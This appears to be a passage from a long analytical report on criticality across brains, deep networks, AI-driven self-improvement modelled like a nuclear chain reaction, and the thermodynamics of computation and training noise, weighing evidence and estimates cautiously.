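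In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported such cascades, which they called neuronal avalanches, in slices of rat cortex. They recorded seven cultures for a total of 70 hours with 60-electrode grids. They divided time into steps of a few milliseconds and counted each unbroken run of active steps as one avalanche. The number of avalanches that reached n electrodes was proportional to n^(−1.5), and the exponent for duration was close to −2. By this law, an hour with 10,000 single-electrode avalanches would also have about 21 that covered all 60 electrodes. They also estimated k directly from the first two steps of each avalanche, and got 1.04 for avalanches that started at one electrode and 0.90 for those that started at several. But the size exponent depended on the length of the time step, and was −1.5 when the step matched the average interval between signals.

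They also had some evidence from interventions. When they weakened inhibition with a drug, most avalanches became either very small or very large, and the power law disappeared until they washed the drug out. In simulated networks, the output carried the most information about the input when k was close to 1. At lower values the signal died out, and at higher values almost any input activated most of the network.

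### The same power laws without a critical point

Touboul and Destexhe simulated 2,000 neurons with no connections between them. Each neuron fired at random, but all shared a firing rate that fluctuated and sometimes fell to zero. The avalanches still followed power laws, with exponents of −1.47 for size and −1.9 for duration.

The duration law has a simple explanation if the shared rate changes slowly. Let x be the probability that the whole population stays silent for one time step. An avalanche of T steps needs a silent step, T active ones and another silent step, which together have probability x²(1 − x)^T. In a large population, a slight change in the shared rate changes x enormously, so x is about equally likely to have any order of magnitude. This gives each value of x a weight proportional to 1/x, and the frequency of avalanches lasting T steps is then proportional to

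∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2))

For long avalanches, this is close to 1/T², the same law as for a critical branching process.

Touboul and Destexhe also simulated a standard model of cortex by Nicolas Brunel, in which the neurons are connected. The model gave similar exponents over a wide range of settings away from any transition. In those settings, disturbances died out within milliseconds, whereas they should fade slowly near a critical point.

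Another weakness of the 2003 recordings is that the electrodes measured local field potentials, which combine the electrical signals of many cells. When Touboul and Destexhe calculated these potentials for simulated networks, they found power laws in every case they tried, even for independent neurons that fired at a constant rate.

### Tests beyond the power law

Some early critics doubted that the avalanches followed power laws. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, found that a power law fitted avalanche sizes significantly better than exponential, lognormal or gamma distributions. This answers the doubt about the fit but doesn't show what causes the power law.

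A more demanding test compares three exponents. Suppose the number of avalanches of size s is proportional to s^(−τ), the number lasting T steps is proportional to T^(−α), and the average size of those lasting T steps is proportional to T^γ. In a broad class of critical systems, the exponents must satisfy

γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

In *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, a 2019 news release from Washington University in St. Louis, the neuroscientist Keith Hengen says that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". He calls the relation between their exponents the only true signature of criticality so far.

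At first, this test seemed to distinguish critical systems from non-critical ones. Touboul and Destexhe measured γ = 1.50 in their version of the Brunel model, where the formula predicts 2.64, and 1.4 in the unconnected neurons, where it predicts about 1.9. In 2021, however, they found that both models can pass if the fit leaves out the longest avalanches. Experimenters usually have to leave these out too, because they record too few of them.

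Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, replies that the unconnected neurons get their apparent criticality from the shared input. He adds that they don't process information, their avalanches don't depend on connections, and their activity lacks the long memory that researchers find in real brains. The first two of these points are good reasons to reject this model. The third is weaker, because a shared input with a long memory could give the activity of unconnected neurons a long memory too.

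Beggs also reran the Brunel model without its constant random input, activating 320 of its 1,000 neurons once. The activity spread when inhibition was weak, soon stopped when it was strong, and faded slowly at an inhibition strength of about 3. The amount of information the responses carried about the stimulus peaked near the same value. Touboul and Destexhe had found no such peak, but they had measured how varied the firing patterns were, and random input makes patterns more varied without making them more informative. So the model has a transition where information transmission peaks, at least when the outside input is weak. That doesn't establish that a real brain, which receives input all the time, operates there.

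Better estimates of k suggest that brains operate near a critical point rather than exactly at one. Beggs cites recordings from 14 monkeys, cats and rats in which k averaged 0.9875. At that value, one active neuron would lead to about 80 firings in total. *A Minimal Network of Brain Dynamics* (2025) describes living networks as "quasi-critical" because outside stimuli keep them from reaching a true critical point.

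Researchers also disagree about which transition the brain is near. The original hypothesis put the critical point between low and high activity, but Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that in anaesthetised rats it separated synchronised from incoherent firing. If the rat result is right, k is not the quantity that matters most.

The debate is still open. Hengen and Woodrow Shew analysed 143 datasets for *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* and attribute the long controversy to one methodological choice unrelated to what the brain is doing. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain". But *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) again explains avalanche sizes by a mechanism that needs no critical point. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens,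 Rajpal and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from a critical point, with those linked to arousal the closest. If that holds elsewhere, whether "the brain" is critical may be too coarse a question.

In their November 2026 editorial *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, Erdi and Ribeiro still ask what would count as definitive evidence. They describe a study in which Li and colleagues kept a simulated network's behaviour fixed and found that changing only how they processed the measurements could heavily distort the exponents. Evidence from interventions, such as the drug experiment, seems more promising than another fitted exponent, because it shows how the tissue responds when moved away from its usual state.

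### A critical point that follows from the equations

In some artificial networks, researchers can calculate where the critical point is before making any measurements. Take a deep network of ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Before training, each unit multiplies its n inputs by random weights and adds them up. If the weights have a variance of v/n, the average square of the sum is v times the average square of the inputs. The sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so blocking the negative half removes half of the average square. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's strength by

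v/2

Over 50 layers, a signal shrinks to 0.5% of its original strength at v = 1.8, keeps its strength at v = 2, and grows to about 117 times its original strength at v = 2.2. (Researchers often quote v itself as the weight variance.) The corrections that training sends backwards through the layers grow or shrink by the same factor. As in the branching process, the boundary is at a multiplier of exactly 1 per step. A signal fades to about a third of its strength over 9 layers at v = 1.8 and over 100 layers at v = 1.98, and this number of layers grows without limit as v approaches 2.

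Experiments agree with the calculation. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image classifier with v = 2. They could not train the same network with an older rule, v = 1, which leaves about a billionth of the signal after 30 layers. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of up to 300 layers with S-shaped units in place of ReLUs. The maximum depth they could train matched the calculated distance that signals travel, and it increased close to the boundary. They also found that even a little dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed the critical point and limited the trainable depth.

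This case avoids the weakness of the argument from power laws. The control parameter is known, the calculation describes the network itself, and experimenters can move the parameter to either side of the boundary and see training fail. The calculation also explains why being near the boundary helps, though only for training deep networks from random starting weights. It doesn't imply that a trained language model is at a critical point, or that critical starting weights improve its answers.

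Modern designs make the boundary less important. Normalisation rescales the signals at each layer to a standard size, so their strength no longer depends on v. But in 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that with batch normalisation, a common type, the corrections travelling backwards grow exponentially with depth unless the network also has skip connections.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which on its own can make the strength grow too fast. If the input and output are uncorrelated and v = 2, the strength doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. If the network normalises each layer's input before processing it, every layer adds the same fixed amount, so the strength grows only by a factor of about 51. Language models commonly combine normalisation with skip connections in this way, and their designers don't have to set v to one critical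 value.

### Where do scaling laws come from?

Most power laws in language models differ in kind from those for neuronal avalanches. An avalanche law describes how often events of different sizes occur in one system, whereas a scaling law describes how the loss changes across separately trained models. Still, Huang and Deng write that the regularity of scaling laws suggests a comparison with systems near a critical point.

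The comparison has some basis, but a quantity that falls as a power of size is not a sign of criticality, even in a magnet. At its critical temperature, the simple magnet from the start of this report has a typical magnetisation proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of spins. At twice that temperature, far from the critical point, the typical magnetisation is proportional to N^(−1/2), because random fluctuations average out.

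Other explanations start from the structure of the data. Suppose a model predicts well when it has seen a similar example. If examples vary along two independent dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes four times as many examples, and with ten dimensions, about a thousand times as many. The error then falls as a power of the number of examples, with a smaller exponent when the data have more dimensions. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan trained small networks on artificial tasks whose dimension they could control, and the exponents changed roughly as this explanation predicts.

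Another explanation is that text contains many separate facts and skills, a few common and most rare. Suppose the i-th most common one contributes to the loss in proportion to 1/i², and a model learns them in order. About 5.8% of the original loss then remains after ten skills and 0.6% after a hundred, so the remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of skills learned. Even if the model learns each skill abruptly, the total loss follows a smooth power law. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, in which models learned common patterns before rare facts, are consistent with this explanation.

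Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Experiment | If the data explain the law | If a critical point explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the structure of the data but not the network | The exponent changes in a predictable way | The exponent stays the same, unless the change alters the universality class |
| Vary a training setting over a wide range | The power law persists | The power law breaks down away from a special value |
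| Repeat each training run many times | No setting has unusually large variation | Variation between runs peaks near the special value |

The evidence so far favours the data as the source of the power laws. Scaling laws appear in many models that nobody tuned to a critical value, and Sharma and Kaplan changed the exponent by changing the task. A defender of criticality could answer that training alone brings networks to a critical point, just as some physicists think sandpiles reach one without tuning. To support that, someone would have to push a network away from the supposed critical point and show that training brings it back.

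### A claim about pruned networks

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, use a scaling law as evidence for a phase of matter. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They applied dropout during both training and testing, varying the two rates separately, and measured how the test loss changed as they increased the number of training images from 10,000 to 60,000.

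They report three phases. With little dropout, more data lowered the loss. With little dropout in training but a lot in testing, more data raised it. With a lot of dropout in training, the network hardly learned, and the amount of data made little difference. In the first phase, the loss fell as a power law. They compare this to certain two-dimensional materials in which correlations fade as a power law throughout a phase. Such a phase ends in a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, so they looked for one at the boundary between the first two phases.

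In a plot of loss against the testing dropout rate, the curves for different amounts of data crossed at a dropout rate of about 0.6 in the main example. They had to cross somewhere, because more data lowered the loss on one side of the plot and raised it on the other. A phase transition also requires the curves to cross at a single point and become steeper around it in a consistent way.

Pan and colleagues tested this by rescaling the curves with two formulas, one for a BKT transition and one for an ordinary continuous transition. The table gives the mismatch between the rescaled curves under each formula. The mismatch should be about 1 if only random error remains.

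| Dropout rate in training | BKT formula | Ordinary formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 184 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 188 | 181 |

Neither formula fits within the errors, and neither is clearly better. They are hard to tell apart because the range of sizes is so narrow. With the values fitted at a training rate of 0.1, the change becomes about 25% sharper between 10,000 and 60,000 images under both formulas. Even with ten million images, it would be 2.0 times as sharp as at 10,000 under the BKT formula and 2.3 times under the ordinary one. The BKT formula also has an exponent that should be 0.5 in the standard theory, but the fits gave 0.8 to 1.1.

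Pan and colleagues call their identification phenomenological, meaning that they based it on a matching pattern and did not derive it from the network's equations. But they found the same three regions in networks of several widths and depths, which is good evidence that the regions are real.

More data may have raised the loss in the second region for a simpler reason. Networks trained on more images may become more confident, and when dropout makes their answers wrong, confident answers add more to the loss. If two networks both get an image wrong, one that gives the right digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. Accuracy in that region changed little with more data while the loss rose, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by scaling down the networks' confidence without changing their answers and seeing whether the loss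 still rises with more data.

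## Can AI progress sustain itself as a nuclear chain reaction does?

In the branching process behind the neuronal avalanches, cascades die out if the multiplication factor k is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. Nuclear reactors have the same threshold, and people have compared machine intelligence to reactors since 1950.

### From Turing's pile to the intelligence explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing responded to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He suggested that an idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then nothing, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, the early name for a reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until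 it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, but that in a few "supercritical" minds an idea can grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether anybody could make a supercritical machine.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument shows that the machine could improve on itself, but not that the improvements would continue at the same pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points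 out that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a question about the return an AI gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He used the first nuclear reactor to show how much can depend on the size of that return.

### The first reactor

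When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or get absorbed, and others split more nuclei. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. In Chicago, Enrico Fermi's group built the first reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. On 2 December 1942 they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until k reached about 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in ln 2/ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations.

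Fission releases most neutrons at once, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay an average of 13 seconds later. A generation of prompt neutrons lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, and the delayed neutrons raise the average to nearly a tenth of a second. They also raise the reaction's doubling time to more than a minute and a half, from the roughly one second it would have been without them.

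The reactor was controllable because its chain reaction needed delayed neutrons to sustain itself. With prompt neutrons alone, k was about 0.994, so the reaction could grow only as delayed neutrons arrived, which gave the operators time to push the rods back in. If total k had been 1.01, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction, and it would have doubled about every fifth of a second.

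Fermi's group had worked out in advance when the pile would become critical. Yudkowsky stresses that someone who merely extrapolated the earlier readings would have wrongly expected the neutron level to rise and then level off again, as it had each time the operators pulled the rod out a little further.

### The feedback as an equation

Economists and AI forecasters have replaced the comparison with explicit models. In a simple one, A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. I is all the research input so far, and

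A = I^r

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. At r = 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for quality to double.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computer chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the amount of research is then proportional to the quality of the software. In suitable units,

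dI/dt = A = I^r

Dividing by I gives the growth rate of research input, I^(r−1). The growth rate of software quality is r times that. Since research input can only increase, both rates fall over time if r is below 1, stay constant if r is 1, and rise if r is above 1. The table illustrates this, assuming the first doubling of software quality takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
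|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | never |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

When r is above 1, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Any real process would hit a limit first, so the last column shows only that the equation must eventually stop applying. Values of r below 1 are less reassuring than a subcritical reactor, because at r = 0.8 software still becomes a thousand times better in 25 years, even though progress keeps slowing.

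### How large is r?

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Cunningham and colleagues take both growth rates to be about threefold a year, which makes r about 1. Their figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. But they also list other estimates of efficiency, and staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, so r depends heavily on which figures are used.

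| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if inputs triple each year | r if inputs double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.10 | 3.32 |

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two analyses in 2025. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past rates of improvement that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so they are not independent evidence.

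The research group Epoch AI has estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that much of the probability lies above 1 but that the ranges also include values below 1. They add that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect, and they call for experiments.

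A range that includes both 0.4 and 3.6 covers almost every outcome in the first table. These estimates make accelerating feedback a serious possibility, but we can't conclude much more from r alone.

### Limits on computing power and falling returns

The model assumes that doubling the quality of software doubles the amount of research. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and more capable AI does not supply those directly. Suppose that doubling A multiplies research effort by only 2^s. Progress then speeds up on its own only if the gain of the whole loop,

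G = r × s

is above 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, a common economic formula makes research effort proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Then s is ½, and r has to be above 2.

The limit is tighter if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more computers. If the two are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), its research effort rises about 30-fold. With the square-root formula, which has an elasticity of 1, it rises 10-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, however much labour the laboratory adds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of its model, labour and computing power were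 substitutes. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, each was of little use without the other.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. That helps if small experiments are informative, but some improvements show their value only at large scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. Past estimates of r come from years when training runs kept growing, so they include gains that researchers would have missed with fixed computing power.

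Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. In another of his invented examples, which compares models a year apart, an apparent 3.3-fold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold once computing power is held fixed. If inputs tripled in that year, r would fall from 1.10 to 0.83, so even a modest correction matters when the estimates are this close to the threshold.

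Returns may also fall as research continues. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient in that respect. If AI makes half of the work a thousand times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could cause a "growth spurt", in which the gain is above 1 for a while and then drops. Returns could also rise. The same researchers think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

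Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the gain of the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those points would have to double research effort, so each would have to raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold increase came from the previous 16 points, each point added about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, a gain of about 0.56. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the return per point has probably been rising. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and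 rapid acceleration.

### What would correspond to delayed neutrons?

The best candidate is training time. Eth and Davidson note that developers need months to train a large model from scratch, so even strong feedback might have to wait for each new generation. Even with this delay, software would improve 16-fold in a year if each training run took three months and each generation's software were twice as good as the last.

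In the reactor, the delay mattered because the neutrons released immediately could not sustain the reaction alone. The corresponding question for AI is whether the gain would still be above 1 without training new models from scratch. Developers can also improve an existing model by training it further, giving it better tools or running it more efficiently. If these quicker improvements are enough to sustain an acceleration, the months needed to train a new model would not restrain it. No published estimate separates these improvements from those that come from training new models.

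Reactor engineers can count on the delay in a chain reaction because the decay times of fission fragments are constants of nature. In AI development, however, acceleration itself could remove the delay that training runs impose, because better algorithms shorten the runs and shortening them is one of the main aims of the research.

### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that later models had gone below 0.8. He thinks 2027 could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics.

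Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) presented METR's analysis of 13 of these models. The analysis fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio partly reflects how flat the first line is. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, roughly as much as the first line falls in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI was improving its models in other ways then. He also mentions that the test data were limited and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss.

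gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no feedback. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully. Once it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. METR's fit puts the bend in the curve at about that time.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December and raised the same limitation.

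More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. According to METR, the assessors could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

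Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what this would require. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which did not speed up, so software progress must have become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes about 6 to 9 times as much effective labour. The required multiple keeps rising because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

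In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger doubts that AI's help is the main cause, because OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. That change came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up a year later. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was the measure that gives models few attempts and no outside tools. METR's assessors saw evidence that is not public, so their judgement deserves weight, but the public data fit either explanation.

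### What a faster trend says about the gain

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, that would not show that r or G is above 1. The growth rate of software quality is r times the growth rate of cumulative research, so faster growth in research speeds up progress at any value of r. Suppose AI permanently makes researchers ten times as productive in a single step, while their number keeps tripling every year. Software at first improves ten times as fast as before. After one year it improves only 1.4 times as fast as before, and after two years 1.1 times, because the extra research also uses up more of the easy discoveries.

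If AI's help grows along with its abilities, the speed-up can last. When the gain is below 1 and the outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, the pace of progress eventually settles at

1/(1 − G)

times what it would be without feedback. This is the formula for the average size of a chain reaction below the critical point. A gain of 0.5 doubles the pace. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a gain of 0.60 to 0.67, and even a sevenfold increase in the pace of software progress would need a gain of only 0.86. The same increases could equally be the early part of an acceleration with a gain above 1. To tell these apart, researchers would have to estimate the gain itself, or see whether progress keeps speeding up when staff and computing power stop growing.

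Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view by examining each step of the feedback loop separately. The Anthropic evidence suggests that more capable models add more research labour than he had expected. It counts against the most extreme view of computing limits, on which extra labour barely helps, but doesn't exclude a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but writes that "it could still go either way".

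According to the formula, the number of neutrons in a reactor corresponds to the pace of AI progress, not to the AI's ability. Someone who reasoned only from the reactor would therefore be wrong about AI both below and above the threshold. Below it, and without outside input, a reactor's chain reaction dies out, whereas AI would keep its abilities and improve them more and more slowly. Above it, neutrons multiply exponentially because each generation takes the same time, but AI progress in the model is faster than exponential because each round of improvement takes less time than the last.

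The nuclear case therefore gives no reason to think AI progress is more likely to sustain itself. Whether it does depends on r, on how much research AI can do with a given number of computers, and on how both change. But the nuclear case is a good example of how to approach a threshold. As Fermi's group added layers, the neutron count rose roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − k), and they used those readings to predict when k would reach 1. AI developers could do something similar by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much research their models contribute. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures, most of which the companies have not released.

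## What does thermodynamics establish about learning and intelligence?

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, energy and disorder, and people apply it to AI in three ways. Some apply a physical law directly to computers, which requires only that computers be physical objects. Others borrow the equations of heat to describe how a network learns, which requires evidence that the network obeys them. A few argue that physics favours intelligence, and even that we should therefore build more of it. The first claim requires a derivation from physics to intelligence, and the second also requires a reason to value the result.

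### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 leaves it with one possible state instead of two. Total disorder can't fall, so the erasure must release enough heat to add at least as much disorder to the surroundings as the bit loses. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) notes that experimenters verified the limit in 2012.

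Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits, or 16 to 64 bits for 16-bit numbers.

The answer is very different if one compares whole outputs instead. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) takes 1.8 joules as a typical cost of generating one token and puts current hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times above the limit. Counting only the 17 bits needed to pick one token out of 100,000 gives about the same ratio, but this treats the trillion or so operations behind that choice as unnecessary.

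| Task | Energy used (joules) | Bits erased | Landauer minimum (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, realistic estimate | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 64 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.4 million |
| One operation, ideal design | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 million |
| One token, output only | 1.8 | 17 | 4.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The ratios for a single operation are more useful, because nobody knows how to produce a good token without a great many operations. They show that Landauer's bound will not stop AI hardware from improving any time soon. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Even at that pace, a few-million-fold gap would take about 35 years to close.

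Engineers may not be able to close the large gap between current chips and Landauer's bound. Much of a chip's energy goes to moving data, which the bound doesn't cover. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives figures by which fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 × 10⁻¹² joules, some 500 times as much as the arithmetic done on it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats it as an open question whether engineering will approach the limit or stall well short. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never discards any could avoid it. Such reversible computing is possible in principle, but the known general methods need far more memory or far more time.

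The bound also does not determine how many operations intelligence requires. A brain running on 10 watts is about 450 times as efficient as the B200 if it performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, but about half as efficient if it performs 10¹³. Sandberg (2016) remarks in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that assuming a number of operations and then calculating energy use "will give you any answer you want".

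*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016) proves a related law about learning. In a class of simple networks, the information a network learns can't exceed the total entropy produced in learning it. At room temperature, learning ten trillion bits could take as little as 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Training a large language model takes more than 10¹² joules, so the law doesn't constrain anyone who trains models today.

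### When training noise acts like heat

The temperature in Landauer's bound is physical temperature, which a thermometer can measure. The "temperature" of training is a different quantity. A training program started from the same random numbers produces the same network whether the chip is warm or cool.

A training program usually estimates which way to move the parameters from a small random batch of examples, so every step contains some noise. Suppose a single parameter x sits near the bottom of a valley where the loss is ½ax². At each step, the program moves x by

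−η(ax + noise)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If one example gives noise with a variance of s², a batch of B examples gives s²/B. The pull towards the bottom and the random kicks eventually balance, and for small steps the average extra loss is then

ηs²/(4B)

The result does not depend on the steepness a. Likewise, every vibrating spring in a warm object holds an average energy of ½kT however stiff it is, which physicists call equipartition. The learning rate divided by the batch size therefore acts as the temperature. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the probability of finding the network at a particular setting is proportional to e^(−loss/temperature), the formula for a physical system in thermal equilibrium.

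By this formula, halving the learning rate should reduce the noise as much as doubling the batch size. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which increasing the batch size often gave similar results to lowering the learning rate. But in the models that *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) examines, the effective temperature is highest at intermediate batch sizes, whereas the formula predicts that it is highest at the smallest.

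A more serious difficulty is that real training noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. If the noise has four times the variance along one direction as along another, the first direction is four times as "hot", and no single temperature describes the network. If the noisiest direction also lies at an angle to the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, the parameters tend to circulate. Water heated gently from below can likewise keep moving in a steady pattern, because it is hotter at the bottom than at the top.

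Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured the noise in three image-recognition networks and found it confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They also followed a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, repeating components in its movement. Under one further assumption about the circulating part of a network's movement, they proved that training favours low values of a function that matches the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions.

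Because of this difference, taking the word "temperature" literally can lead to badly wrong predictions about how long training takes to escape from a valley in the loss. In thermal equilibrium, the escape time grows exponentially with the valley's depth divided by the temperature. If that ratio is 10, halving the temperature makes the escape about 22,000 times slower. Huang and Deng describe a calculation for one common type of loss in which the escape time is instead a power of the learning rate, so each halving of the learning rate multiplies the escape time by the same factor.

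### Thermodynamic laws for neural networks

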